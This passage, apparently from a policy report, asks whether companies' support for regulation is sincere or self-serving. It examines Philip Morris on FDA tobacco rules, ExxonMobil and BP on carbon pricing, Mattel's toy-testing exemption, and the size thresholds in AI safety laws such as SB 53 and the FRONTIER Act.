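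The bill had no important size threshold, but the cut-off date had a similar effect because it separated old products from new ones. The date is also consistent with an attempt to exclude rivals, though the evidence that Philip Morris shaped it is weak. The company did shape the menthol exemption, which is more consistent with forestalling.

The company did fairly well on the consistency test. The Washington Examiner's *Obama teams with Philip Morris to beat 'tobacco industry'* (2009) reported that its parent, Altria, spent $83 million on lobbying between 2003 and mid-2009, more than the rest of the industry combined. That total covers every subject Altria lobbied on, but the column also describes an Altria lobbyist privately asking a Republican congressman to back the bill in 2004. The company's conduct in court was harder to reconcile with its new image. While it supported a bill to outlaw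 the word "light", it argued that federal law barred smokers from suing over deceptive "light" advertising. The Supreme Court rejected that argument by five votes to four, according to The Tan Sheet's *Cigarette pre-emption claims up in smoke* (2008).

Philip Morris failed the tightening test in 1998 but passed it later. It kept supporting regulation after the 2004 bill took away much of what it had asked for, and again after Democrats won Congress and made passage more likely. In CSP Daily News' *Drawing Old Battle Lines*, Altria's Steven Parrish endorsed the reintroduced legislation "in its entirety". A company that was simply stalling should have found a reason to withdraw its support by then.

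The observer would probably have concluded that Philip Morris was acting in its own interest and mainly wanted to hold off its rivals. The rivals' opposition fits that conclusion, but they were no less self-interested. Reynolds said it could accept the FDA as its regulator, but not if the agency could make cigarettes that smokers would not want. Lorillard complained of "insurmountable barriers" to less harmful products, according to CSP Daily News' *Obama Bound*. The complaint had some merit, but both companies also stood to lose sales. They backed regulation in principle but opposed the bill that could pass. On the tightening test, that looks more like forestalling than Philip Morris's conduct after 2004 does.

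### What the internal papers show

McDaniel and Malone searched an archive that the 1998 settlement had opened to the public. They found over 18,000 documents, of which about 3,000 were relevant, most of them from 2000 and 2001. The documents confirm that Philip Morris was acting in its own interest, but market share is not their main theme.

The company wanted above all to become respectable. In March 2001 Parrish told the board that regulation was part of a plan to make Philip Morris a normal, legitimate company again and end its isolation. A poll that month found that 50 percent of adults had an unfavourable view of the company, and that the figure fell to 35 percent once they knew it supported FDA regulation. The company had a commercial reason to improve its image, which was hurting its share price, political influence and staff morale.

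Philip Morris publicly justified its position by citing a need for predictability. This may have been true, but the company had also run 12 focus groups to find out which explanation people would believe. Participants found business reasons more plausible than moral ones. In an internal memo, the company then settled on "stability, predictability and uniformity" as core messages. A company may therefore admit self-interest because market research showed that people would believe it.

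Philip Morris also wanted protection from lawsuits. In 2000 John Scruggs, its chief lobbyist, learned that a draft Senate bill would repeal a clause in a 1965 law that courts had used to block some claims for damages against cigarette makers. He told colleagues that he had promised to do everything possible to kill any bill with such a provision. The company's published terms did not include this condition. Philip Morris also cited its support for FDA regulation as proof that it had reformed when it defended itself against the federal government's racketeering suit.

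The papers also contain plain evidence of forestalling. Executives thought some regulation was inevitable and expected milder terms from the Republican Congress of 2001 than from a later Democratic one. A company lawyer, Mark Berlind, had already recommended what he called sensible regulation in a confidential 1998 paper. Anne Landman, who researches tobacco documents, writes that under his proposal adults would remain free to take the inherent risks of smoking, while the government would make sure that manufacturers added no further risks and kept consumers informed. Glantz and colleagues think the plan would also have helped to shift liability away from the company.

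Philip Morris looks less consistent in the papers than in its public record. In June 2001 Parrish told *The Washington Post* that the company did not back one of that year's two Republican bills, while its public relations firm appears to have been preparing talking points and letters for the bill's sponsor to use. The company hid its support because it did not want to seem to be dictating terms to Congress. A consistency test that checks only for secret opposition would miss this.

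The tests therefore detected self-interest but probably got its form wrong. They cover gains and losses under the rule itself, but much of what Philip Morris hoped to gain was in its reputation and in the courts. In the model of endorsement from the previous section, its r was unusually large. The tightening test was also too easy to pass for a company trying to forestall a harsher law. A company that expects the next Congress to be harsher may keep supporting a bill as the terms get worse, because the alternative is getting worse too.

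Still, I would not rule out that Philip Morris wanted to exclude rivals. When McDaniel and Malone searched the archive, it held only 115 of the company's documents from 2003 and none from 2004, the years when the company accepted the stricter bill. Lawyers also had good reason to keep any talk of harming competitors out of writing. McDaniel and Malone suspected that the company endorsed the bill knowing it would fail. That could explain its endorsement in 2004, but not its support over the next five years.

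### Why health groups backed the bill

Matthew Myers, president of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, explained in *FDA legislation* (2007) why health groups supported the bill alongside Philip Morris. The company's endorsement had prompted them to review the bill again, and they still concluded that it would save lives. They had opposed the weak bills of 2001, so in Myers's view Philip Morris, rather than the health groups, had changed its position. The bill had the support of 63 major health organizations, and without it the government could not require any change to a cigarette.

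Myers also argued that since every other tobacco company opposed the bill, most of the industry must think it bad for business. This argument is weaker, because a law can hurt most companies in an industry and still help the largest. McDaniel and Malone found that a Philip Morris lawyer had already told a congressman that the other companies' opposition was useful, because it would keep the effort from looking "pro-tobacco".

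Some public health experts thought the deal conceded too much to the tobacco industry. Joel Nitzkin of the American Association of Public Health Physicians said in *Congress and Menthols* (Harper's, 2008) that the bill offered "the image of FDA authority, but not the substance". Glantz and colleagues accepted that the law had many strengths, but objected that it gave tobacco interests three nonvoting seats on the FDA's scientific advisory committee and required the agency to consider whether a rule would create demand for contraband. They feared years of lawsuits. They also recalled the 1965 law, which put warnings on cigarette packs but blocked state and local limits on advertising for over forty years. Their best argument was that advocates had struck the deal when Republicans controlled Congress and did not reopen it after the 2008 election, when they might have got more.

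### What happened afterwards

The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids recorded that Reynolds, Lorillard and other companies soon sued to block the law's marketing limits and its rule on claims of reduced risk. Philip Morris did not join them, and in 2012 a federal appeals court upheld most of the law.

Philip Morris did not gain a monopoly. Its share of the cigarette market stayed near half through the 2010s and then slipped, while Reynolds bought Lorillard in 2015. Philip Morris might have lost more of the market without the law, so this does not prove that its rivals were wrong. Smoking fell from about 21 percent of American adults in 2009 to under 12 percent in 2022, but it was already falling before the law, and taxes, smoke-free laws and e-cigarettes may have contributed.

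The cut-off date mattered most to e-cigarette makers, who had hardly any American business in 2007. When the FDA extended its authority to e-cigarettes in 2016, almost every product was newer than the cut-off date and so needed the agency's approval. The FDA rejected the great majority of applications. In 2023 Altria bought NJOY, one of the few companies with an approved e-cigarette.

Barker had predicted that Philip Morris would sue over FDA rules it disliked. In 2015 the company joined other manufacturers in challenging FDA guidance on label changes, and won in part. In 2020 it sued over the graphic warnings that the 2009 law required. Altria also opposed the FDA's 2022 proposal to ban menthol cigarettes, which the Trump administration withdrew in January 2025.

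## ExxonMobil and the carbon tax: support in principle, opposition to each bill

Philip Morris lobbied for a particular bill until it became law. ExxonMobil said in 2009 that it favoured a carbon tax, a charge on each ton of carbon dioxide released by burning fuel, but nearly a decade later its critics could not name a carbon tax bill it had endorsed. BP also supported carbon pricing, which charges for emissions through either a tax or tradable permits. In 2018 it spent $13 million opposing a carbon fee in Washington State, and in 2021 it backed a state law that put a higher price on carbon.

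A company takes very little risk if it endorses a policy in general terms and then objects to each actual proposal as the wrong version. When there is no bill, its endorsement can't help to pass one, so p in the model of endorsement is zero and the company improves its reputation without giving anything up. When legislators propose a different policy, the company can also say that it supports action and objects only to that proposal.

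A single objection can't reveal the pattern, because any bill may have real faults. Suppose a principled supporter would reject half of all drafts, and a company using its support to forestall regulation would reject 95 percent (both figures are invented). If we initially give a company a 30 percent chance of being principled, one rejection lowers that to 18 percent and five lower it to under 2 percent. But this calculation assumes the rejections are independent. If all five bills had the same defect, and the company had named it in advance, the five rejections together would be hardly stronger evidence than the first alone.

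### ExxonMobil's positions from 2009 to 2018

In January 2009, twelve days before Barack Obama became president, ExxonMobil's chief executive, Rex Tillerson, argued for a carbon tax in a speech that Tax Notes published as *Exxon Mobil CEO Advocates Carbon Tax* (2009). Obama wanted a cap-and-trade system, in which the government limits total emissions and companies trade permits. That October, after the House had passed a cap-and-trade bill, a company press release, *Global Energy Solutions Require New Technology & Free Markets, Says Tillerson* (2009), called a tax more direct and transparent. MasterResource, a free-market energy blog, concluded that Tillerson had only called the tax the lesser evil, and that this position let the company fight cap-and-trade. *Inside Exxon's playbook*, by Greenpeace's reporters at Unearthed, reached much the same conclusion from the other side of the debate.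 It also quotes Tillerson in 2013, after the cap-and-trade bill had failed, saying "I would not support putting a carbon tax in place today". He thought technology and less intrusive policies could still achieve a lot. But a company that backed a tax only to forestall stricter regulation would behave the same way, because it would need the milder alternative only while the threat lasted.

ExxonMobil has had several chances to support a carbon tax bill. It opposed two in Massachusetts, according to the Energy and Policy Institute, a critic of the company that concedes the bills may not have met all of ExxonMobil's criteria. ExxonMobil wanted a revenue-neutral tax, whose proceeds would offset other taxes, but one of the bills would have spent a fifth of the revenue on transport and clean energy.

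In 2015 Representative Ted Lieu asked ExxonMobil's representatives what they would do if he drafted a carbon tax bill. AlterNet (2018) reported that they refused to support one. But in Lieu's own account, in Inside Climate News' *Exxon's Support of a Tax on Carbon*, they said they would take a look and made no commitment either way.

ExxonMobil wrote to Senator Sheldon Whitehouse in July 2016 that it supported a carbon fee, and he put the letter in the Congressional Record (2016). Whitehouse and Senator Brian Schatz, who already had a carbon fee bill, replied that ExxonMobil had neither endorsed it nor lobbied for it (Vaidyanathan, 2016, *Senate Dems question Exxon's climate cred*). A year later they had still seen no lobbying for it, according to the Office of Senator Sheldon Whitehouse (2017). AlterNet reports that ExxonMobil also did not back a 2018 bill from Representative Carlos Curbelo,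 a Republican.

The company did more than make speeches. In 2010 ExxonMobil proposed a carbon fee on transport fuel to California's regulators, in comments that also criticized the state's low-carbon fuel standard. Its spokesman Ken Cohen wrote in 2015 of "countless private briefings" with members of Congress. Gleckman's *Exxon, Yes Exxon, Backs a Carbon Tax* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company was lobbying for the tax because it preferred one to a patchwork of state, federal and international regulations. Many economists would agree with that reason, but so would a company that mainly wanted to get rid of the regulations.

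### The Climate Leadership Council

ExxonMobil helped found the Climate Leadership Council, along with BP, ConocoPhillips, Shell and Total. The Council proposed a carbon tax starting at $40 a ton, with the revenue returned to the public as dividends. In exchange, the government would phase out other carbon regulations. The Intercept (2018) reported that the plan would also have protected fossil fuel companies from lawsuits over climate change. A company facing such lawsuits might be better off under the plan even after paying the tax.

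In 2018 ExxonMobil pledged $1 million over two years to the Council's lobbying arm, Americans for Carbon Dividends. No oil company had made a major contribution to that campaign before, according to Argus Media's *ExxonMobil throws $1mn into carbon tax push*. The pledge was small compared with ExxonMobil's federal lobbying, which totaled more than $119 million between 2011 and 2021 according to *Analysis of the Fossil Fuel Industry's Legislative Lobbying and Capital Expenditures* (2021), a report by the House Oversight Committee's Democratic staff.

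The staff also counted each time a company or its outside lobbyists listed a bill in a quarterly disclosure. Carbon-pricing bills made up 18 of ExxonMobil's 3,292 listings, or 0.55 percent. Critics often cite this kind of figure, but it doesn't show which side the company took or how hard it lobbied, and companies concentrate on bills that might pass. It also leaves out state lobbying. BP's share was even lower, at 3 of 956 listings, although BP later backed a state carbon-pricing law.

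The company's political donations also did little to advance the tax. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *To Find Out If ExxonMobil Really Supports a Carbon Tax* found that over the 2018 and 2020 election cycles, members of Congress who rejected climate science received six and a half times as much from ExxonMobil as those who backed carbon tax bills. The company had other reasons to support members who rejected climate science, such as their views on corporate taxes, so the donations mainly suggest that the carbon tax was a low priority.

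### The McCoy recording

In May 2021, reporters from Unearthed, Greenpeace UK's journalism unit, posed as recruitment consultants looking for a Washington lobbyist. They secretly recorded a video call with Keith McCoy, a senior director in ExxonMobil's Washington office, and published extracts on June 30. McCoy said nobody would propose a tax on all Americans. He said "the cynical side of me" knew this, but a carbon tax "gives us a talking point". When the reporter asked whether the calculation was that the tax would never happen, McCoy agreed that it would not.

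The reporter then asked whether supporting the tax made it easier to oppose harsher rules. McCoy nodded, but instead talked about the danger that regulators would hurt the industry through many small measures. Axios' *Exxon lobbyists' unfiltered climate remarks caught on video by Greenpeace* (2021) quotes a passage that Unearthed left out of its article: "Put forth a bill and we'll show you that we'll support that bill". This helps the company's case only a little, because Whitehouse, Schatz and Curbelo had all introduced bills.

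Darren Woods, Tillerson's successor, condemned the remarks and apologized for them. He said they did not represent the company's position and that the two lobbyists Unearthed had recorded, McCoy and a former colleague, had played no part in developing its policies. Two days later he called their comments "disturbing and inaccurate", according to KeyFacts Energy's *ExxonMobil clarify position on climate policy and carbon pricing* (2021). McCoy also apologized and said he had fallen for Greenpeace's deception.

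In August the Council suspended ExxonMobil, as E&E News' *Exxon suspended from climate group after sting tape* reported. The Council had at first stood by the company, and Offshore Engineer's *Exxon Suspended from Climate Advocacy Group It Helped Form* describes the suspension as a U-turn. ExxonMobil called the decision "disappointing and counterproductive" and said it would keep promoting carbon pricing, according to Argus Media's *ExxonMobil suspended from climate group*.

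The recording has limits as evidence. The reporters asked leading questions, and McCoy may have been showing off to people he took for recruiters. House Oversight Committee Republicans (2021) asked Greenpeace for the unedited video. At a hearing that October, which the committee published as *Fueling the Climate Crisis* (2022), their leader, James Comer, called the released clip deceptively edited. The committee's Democrats had joined the request only the day before.

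ExxonMobil agreed with McCoy about the tax's prospects, though, saying in its official reply to Unearthed that "there is not broad support for a tax". So the company knew that its endorsement was unlikely to cost it anything. The endorsement is therefore not evidence of sincerity, though it doesn't prove insincerity either. Excluding rivals is also an unlikely motive, because the tax would have had to pass before it could hurt coal more than the natural gas that ExxonMobil sells.

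### BP in Washington State

BP owns the largest oil refinery in Washington State. In December 2017 it told Governor Jay Inslee's staff that it wanted to work with them on his proposed carbon tax, and it sent 14 conditions, including a rollback of other carbon rules and a ban on new ones. Inside Climate News reconstructed the negotiation from hundreds of emails obtained through a public records request.

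By February 2018 the bill dealt with most of BP's list, though not always in the way BP wanted. Legislators had cut the tax nearly in half and capped it at $30 a ton. They also decided to collect it at wholesale fuel terminals, so refineries would pay nothing on the fuel they burned themselves. BP still wanted refineries to earn credits against the tax by paying for carbon reductions elsewhere. The bill barred local carbon taxes, but BP wanted it to bar other local climate policies too. Two hours before a crucial hearing, BP's lobbyist said the company would take no position.

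Chris Davis, Inslee's climate adviser, called this kind of behaviour "go find me another rock". BP said the legislative session had been too short to reach an agreement. BP's silence hurt the bill, but the Democrats also had a majority of only one, and a powerful Democratic committee chairman opposed the bill because none of the money would go to transport.

Environmental groups then put a carbon fee, Initiative 1631, on the November ballot. It would have started at $15 a ton in 2020 and risen by $2 a year. The oil industry spent $31.2 million against it, including BP's $13 million, and 57 percent of voters rejected it.

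*Wash. girds for ballot brawl over carbon fee* (Sobczyk, 2018) quotes a letter in which BP's refinery manager explained the company's opposition. The measure exempted six of the state's ten largest stationary emitters, including a coal-fired power plant and an aluminium smelter. He argued that the exemptions would undermine the measure's goal and subsidize some companies at the expense of others. BP also said the measure would set a bad precedent for other states. Supporters replied that the coal plant was due to close, that other exempt companies might otherwise move to places where production was dirtier, and that the fee would still cover more than 80 percent of emissions.

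The exemptions were a real weakness, but they were probably not BP's only reason for opposing the initiative. Inslee's bill had also exempted industries such as aluminium and steel, but BP's last objections to it were about credits and local rules. According to *4 oil refiners spend big to stop Initiative 1631* (Bernton, 2018), the fee could have cost the four refiners that paid to defeat it $70 million a year, more than twice what the whole industry spent against it.

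The Chronicle reported that Shell, which also had a refinery in the state, said it could not support the initiative but would not fight it. *Denial, Disinformation, and Doublespeak* (2024), by the House Oversight Committee Democrats and Senate Budget Committee, includes an internal email in which a Shell media manager wrote that the company had wanted to remain a champion of carbon pricing "while appearing neutral" on the vote. That became difficult once the public learned that money Shell had given to the Western States Petroleum Association was going to the campaign against the initiative. The email also mentions a widespread belief, inside the company and across the industry, that the initiative was flawed. Shell may well have sincerely objected to the initiative, even though it was only pretending to be neutral.

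### What BP did next

Five days after the vote, BP's lobbyist sent a state senator the company's own draft of a cap-and-trade bill. In January 2020 BP endorsed a specific bill, SB 5981, and advertised in support of it. It then left three trade groups, including the Western States Petroleum Association, which opposed the bill (Anchorage Daily News, 2020). SB 5981 had little chance of passing that year, so BP still risked little by endorsing it. But in 2021 BP supported a successor, the Climate Commitment Act, which passed.

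Permits under the new law cost $49 a ton at the first auction in 2023 and rose to $63 within the year, according to Grist. Both prices were far above the $15 fee that BP had fought. BP still gave money to the campaign against a 2024 initiative to repeal the law (Mulkern, 2024, *Why BP and Amazon want to save Washington state's carbon market*). Voters defeated the repeal that November.

The law suited BP. Refineries get all their permits free for the first four years and 97 percent after that, but fuel suppliers get no free permits. BP spent about $270 million on making its refinery more efficient, which left it with permits to save or sell. The New Republic reported that BP had helped to draft the law and had recently bought a majority stake in Finite Carbon, a carbon-offset company. When Reuters asked whether BP opposed repeal because its permits would become worthless, the company cited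 state rules against disclosing its market position.

### Four checks

Outsiders can ask whether a company has published the text it would accept, because published terms make it harder for the company to invent objections later. ExxonMobil named some criteria and backed the Council's plan, but neither was a bill Congress could vote on. BP eventually wrote a bill. The same question applies to AI companies that oppose state bills because they prefer a federal law. A company can still publish terms that legislators are bound to refuse, so publication doesn't prove that its support is principled.

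Another test is whether the company's objections shrink as legislators address them. BP did badly on this test in early 2018, when it got most of what it had asked for and still withheld its support. Its demand for a ban on other local climate policies was especially revealing, because meeting it would have weakened the state's climate policy in other respects.

Another test is whether the company has ever backed a bill that could pass. BP did so in 2021. ExxonMobil had not done so at the federal level by 2018, but it had few opportunities because Congress was never close to passing a carbon tax in those years.

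Finally, the actions of the company's trade associations are relevant. American Fuel and Petrochemical Manufacturers, of which ExxonMobil was a member, gave $1 million to defeat Initiative 1631, the same amount that ExxonMobil pledged to the Council's campaign over two years. The American Petroleum Institute endorsed carbon pricing in 2021, but House staff found that it had not reported lobbying on any carbon-pricing bill in the previous decade.

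A principled supporter may also reject bad drafts, as may its trade association, and a company can publish a model bill whether or not its support is principled. The most useful check is therefore whether the company's objections shrink as legislators amend the bill. A principled supporter objects to particular faults, which legislators can remove, so an observer can record the company's first objections and compare them with what it says after the amendments. If ExxonMobil had told Whitehouse and Schatz exactly which changes would win its endorsement, they could have made those changes and seen whether it endorsed the bill. The next most useful check is whether a company backs a bill that could pass, but this requires such a bill to exist.

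A company that passes all four checks may still be acting for profit, as BP's free permits suggest. The checks help show whether a company really wants a law, but to work out why, we still have to ask who bears the cost.

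## Size thresholds and exemptions, from toy testing to AI training compute

Who bears the cost of a rule often depends on a threshold in its definitions, such as a revenue limit, a production volume or, in AI laws, an amount of computation. As American toymakers learned after 2008, a safety rule without such a threshold tends to burden small companies most, because much of the cost of complying is the same however much a company sells.

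### A testing law that hit small toymakers hardest

In 2007 Mattel, the largest American toymaker, and its subsidiary Fisher-Price recalled more than 2 million toys, many of them made in China, over lead and lead paint. They later agreed to a $2.3 million penalty, which the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) announced in *Mattel, Fisher-Price to Pay $2.3 Million Civil Penalty* (2009). Congress responded to the recalls with the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008, which required makers of children's products to have independent laboratories test them.

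Under an exception in the law, the CPSC could approve a "firewalled" laboratory, which a manufacturer owns but must protect from company pressure. The agency approved seven of Mattel's laboratories in the summer of 2009 and two more in April 2010, according to an Associated Press story in the San Mateo Daily Journal. Jill Chuckas, who sold handmade bibs and blankets from her home in Connecticut, complained that Mattel's laboratories "were the ones that didn't catch the problems to begin with". Mattel blamed outside vendors for the recalls and said it still sent some toys to outside laboratories.

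The Associated Press reported that Mattel had "pushed hard" for the exception and had spent about $1.5 million on lobbying. Reason's *Plastic Politics* says that Mattel spent $1 million lobbying for this provision alone, which is hard to check because federal disclosure forms do not divide a company's spending by provision. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Mattel, Inc* lists the House and Senate versions of the bill among the subjects of the company's outside lobbyists, but not what the lobbyists asked for. It also lists a forest-management bill and a bill about import duty on a chemical called Cetalox, apparently because they had the same bill numbers in the next Congress. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Intertek Testing Services NA, Inc* shows that a testing company, which could expect more business from mandatory testing, also had lobbyists on the toy-testing bills.

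The CPSC itself estimated the cost of testing in *Testing and Labeling Pertaining to Product Certification* (Federal Register, 2011). Its example was a toy with a metal part, two plastic parts and four paints. Testing the toy once for every hazard would cost $1,114. The CPSC assumed four rounds of testing a year, which with record-keeping and the toys used up in the tests comes to about $4,670 a year for each product, however many copies the company sells.

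The CPSC then compared three imaginary companies that each receive $4 per toy:

| Company | Products | Copies of each | Annual revenue | Testing cost per toy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 1,000 | 100,000 | $400 million | 5 cents |
| Firm B | 100 | 10,000 | $4 million | 47 cents |
| Firm C, without relief | 10 | 1,000 | $40,000 | $4.67 |

Testing would cost Firm C more than it earned from its toys, Firm B about 12 percent of its revenue, and Firm A 1.2 percent. Under the condition Salop and colleagues derived, Firm A would be better off if the price of toys rose by more than 5 cents. Without a price rise, even Firm A would have reason to complain, because testing would cost it about a quarter of its profit, assuming it earned the 5 percent of revenue that the CPSC took as typical.

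Large manufacturers could also negotiate discounts with testing companies. Under the 2011 rule, a company that tested its toys in its own accredited laboratory needed an outside test only every three years instead of every year, even if the CPSC had not approved that laboratory as firewalled. The CPSC acknowledged that this option would mostly help larger manufacturers and might make smaller ones less competitive.

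*Public Law 112-28*, which Congress passed in August 2011, required the CPSC to find cheaper tests for "small batch manufacturers" or exempt them from outside testing. To qualify, a company could have no more than $1 million in annual revenue, and the relief covered only products of which it made no more than 7,500 units a year. Some tests stayed compulsory, including those for lead in paint and for small parts. The CPSC estimated that Firm C's testing bill would fall from more than $46,000 to about $6,200, which is still 15.6 percent of its revenue. Firm B was too big to qualify.

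The threshold test shows that Mattel shaped an exemption to its own advantage. Its likelier motive was to save money, though this history also fits the view that it used a law prompted by its own recalls to burden its competitors. Mattel had run its own laboratories for about 25 years, according to Apparel News' *CPSIA Testing in Focus, Exemptions for In-House Labs*, and the exemption saved it from paying outsiders to repeat the work, so it was worth having regardless of its effect on small toymakers. Other companies could apply as well. On the day the CPSC approved Mattel's last two laboratories, it also approved those of a paper-products company and a Chinese printer, according to a CPSC notice. A company that wanted to exclude rivals would also have gained more from burdening Firm B than from driving out people who sew bibs at home.

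### Fixed costs and company size

An AI safety law can create the same imbalance. Suppose it costs every company $20 million a year, including staff, to write a safety plan, test models for dangerous abilities and report incidents. The figure is invented, and making it the same for every company is a simplification.

| Annual revenue | Compliance cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.04% |
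| $600 million | 3.3% |
| $100 million | 20% |

The smallest company's burden is 20 percent, which is 500 times the largest company's. If the law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, the smallest company no longer bears that burden. The heaviest burden then falls on the company with $600 million in revenue, which is in much the same position as Firm B.

Revenue can be a misleading measure for AI companies because many of them rely on investors' money. For a company with $100 million in revenue that spends $1 billion a year on research, a $20 million regulatory cost would equal 20 percent of revenue but only 2 percent of the research budget. It would hardly affect that company's ability to compete. It would matter much more to a company that had trained one large model cheaply and had little money left.

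The added cost is also smaller for companies that already do what a law requires. In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic said the bill would formalize practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed.

### The thresholds in AI laws and proposals

Most American proposals combine a compute threshold with a financial test. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares the state and European rules. The two federal proposals in the table are the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), Representative Jay Obernolte's bill in the U.S. House, and a framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June.

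| Law or proposal | Training compute | Money test |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed in 2024) | Over 10^26 FLOP | Training cost of at least $100 million |
| SB 53 (California, in force since January 2026) | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million in annual revenue for the full duties |
| RAISE Act as amended (New York, in force from January 2027) | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
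| EU AI Act, strictest tier | At least 10^25 FLOP | None |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" developer | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, both over 36 months |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large" developer | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending, both over 36 months |
| Anthropic's framework | Over 10^25 FLOP | Over $500 million in annual AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year on AI research and development |

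The table leaves out some smaller categories. SB 1047 also covered models fine-tuned (trained further for a particular use) with at least 10^25 FLOP at a cost of at least $10 million. In the EU, lighter duties begin at 10^23 FLOP, and the European AI Office can place a model below 10^25 in the strictest tier if it considers the model dangerous enough. A pending Massachusetts bill uses the same limits as SB 53.

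A pending Michigan bill, HB 4668, sets its thresholds only in dollars. It covers a model that cost over $5 million in compute if the developer has spent over $100 million on compute for its models in the past year. CSIS thinks the $5 million threshold was meant to cover R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that reportedly cost only $6 million. The first version of New York's RAISE Act had a similar $5 million threshold for distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model, but legislators later removed it.

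The FRONTIER Act's upper tiers require both high revenue and high spending, while Anthropic's framework requires only one of the two. A laboratory that has raised billions of dollars but sells nothing would therefore fall outside both of the Act's upper tiers, however capable its models were. Under Anthropic's framework, it would have full duties once it spent more than $1 billion a year. Under SB 53, it would have only the lighter duties.

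### Who is covered today

Many companies do not publish how much compute they use to train their models, so it is hard to tell which have crossed 10^26 FLOP. CSIS used estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models. As of May 2026, these put three models above the threshold: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. CSIS concluded that in practice SB 53 and the RAISE Act would cover only xAI and OpenAI.

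Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says that SB 53 covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. But it also says that no current model comes anywhere near the law's compute threshold, and Epoch's estimates contradict that claim.

The higher count of companies is probably closer to the truth. SB 1047 paired 10^26 FLOP with a training cost of $100 million, a rough guide to the price of a run that size in 2024. *Our latest work*, from Epoch AI, reports that Anthropic's spending on computing had reached almost $10 billion a quarter by the third quarter of 2026, enough for about a hundred such runs at the 2024 price. Much of that money goes on running models for customers, but it would be very surprising if none of Anthropic's recent models had crossed the threshold.

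The EU AI Act covers more models than the American laws and has no revenue test to exempt smaller developers. Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably used at least 10^25 FLOP. CSIS, also relying on Epoch, counts about eighteen, which is still many more than the American laws cover.

If the FRONTIER Act, which is still only a bill, passed as introduced, its top tier would include the largest companies, very likely including Anthropic. Epoch reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold each year. Working backwards from the latest quarter at that rate gives very roughly $30 billion over 36 months, so Anthropic would reach the $10 billion threshold if about a third of that went on development. The "large" tier would cover well-funded challengers that have started to sell something, since its revenue threshold of $50 million over three years averages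 less than $17 million a year.

Anthropic's framework would cover Anthropic and its main American competitors. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* says it would capture only a small number of companies. The framework's compute threshold is a tenth of SB 53's, but a company must also meet one of the financial thresholds. The lower compute threshold therefore mostly adds smaller models from rich companies, including Anthropic.

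### Who asked for these limits

CSIS traces the 10^26 figure to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which EU negotiators also used as a reference point.

Legislators in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection first set SB 53's revenue limit at $100 million, through amendments meant to avoid overburdening smaller startups. Later amendments raised it to $500 million as part of a package meant to satisfy the bill's opponents, according to the committee's *SB 53* (2025). The increase helped only developers with revenue between $100 million and $500 million, not the largest companies, so it is hard to see it as a favour to incumbents.

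In its letter, Anthropic approved of the exemption, saying that smaller companies were "less likely to develop powerful models" and should not bear unnecessary burdens. This is a weak argument for a revenue limit, because a company that has not trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP is outside the law anyway. The limit affects only small companies that have trained one. But the letter is poor evidence for the charge that Anthropic wanted to exclude rivals, because a company with that aim would want the law to cover small developers of powerful models.

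The companies' trade groups took the opposite side. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued that SB 53 should focus on a model's risk rather than its developer's size. They pointed to DeepSeek as proof that a small company can build a powerful model. California's expert working group on frontier AI had also warned against limits based on developer size, and Governor Newsom had made a similar point about small models when he vetoed SB 1047.

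By the threshold test I have described, the trade groups seem principled, because they wanted the thresholds to be based on risk. But they opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, and the same letter also asked for lower penalties, 60 days to correct violations and no special protection for whistleblowers, all of which would have weakened the bill. Removing the size limit would also have given startups a reason to join the opposition. The argument about risk may be correct, and the groups may have believed it, but it was also useful to anyone who hoped to stop the bill. We therefore can't infer much from a company's position on a threshold until we know whether the company wants the law to pass.

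By that standard, Anthropic's 2026 framework is more informative than its SB 53 letter, because Anthropic chose the framework's thresholds itself. They cover Anthropic and, unlike SB 53, would also put full duties on a challenger that spends heavily but earns little. A skeptic could call that a burden on the competitors Anthropic most needs to worry about. But spending is a better guide than revenue to how capable a company's models are, and $20 million is at most 2 percent of the budget of a company that qualifies through its spending. The thresholds would also leave out a developer that builds a strong model cheaply and has little revenue, even though it could undercut Anthropic's prices.

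### Do these laws shut out small rivals?

Most small companies, such as startups that train a modest model or build an app on someone else's, have no duties under SB 53 as frontier developers. Even a small company that has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP has fairly light duties. Its transparency report must give its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, which someone could write up in an afternoon. The company must also report critical safety incidents and respect the law's protections for whistleblowers, but it does not have to publish a full safety framework.

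The 2008 toy law covered almost everyone at first and exempted small firms three years later, after many had complained. The American AI laws had exemptions from the start, but could still protect large companies from competition in three ways.

A company whose revenue rises from $499 million to $501 million takes on the full duties of SB 53. If these cost $20 million a year and the company keeps 40 cents of each extra dollar of revenue, it needs another $50 million in revenue to cover that cost. Companies might therefore limit their growth to stay below the threshold, or sell themselves to a larger company that already has a compliance department.

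This seems a minor problem for AI companies, because the successful ones grow so fast. A company that triples its revenue each year would go from $500 million to $550 million in about a month. SB 53 also uses the previous calendar year's revenue, which gives a growing company some time to prepare. The FRONTIER Act allows 90 days after a company first qualifies as large, and then requires a safety framework and a yearly outside audit. A company at the bottom of that tier would have more reason to complain. If compliance cost $20 million a year, the company would pay $60 million over three years, more than the $50 million in revenue that brought it into the tier. But it would also have spent at least $1 billion on AI in that time, so compliance would cost at most 6 percent of its development spending.

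**Burdens on open-weight developers and other challengers.** Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, so that anyone can run or modify the model. Rules designed for companies that keep their models on their own servers may fit these developers badly. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, which is much easier for a company that controls every copy. CSIS found no such requirement in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York.

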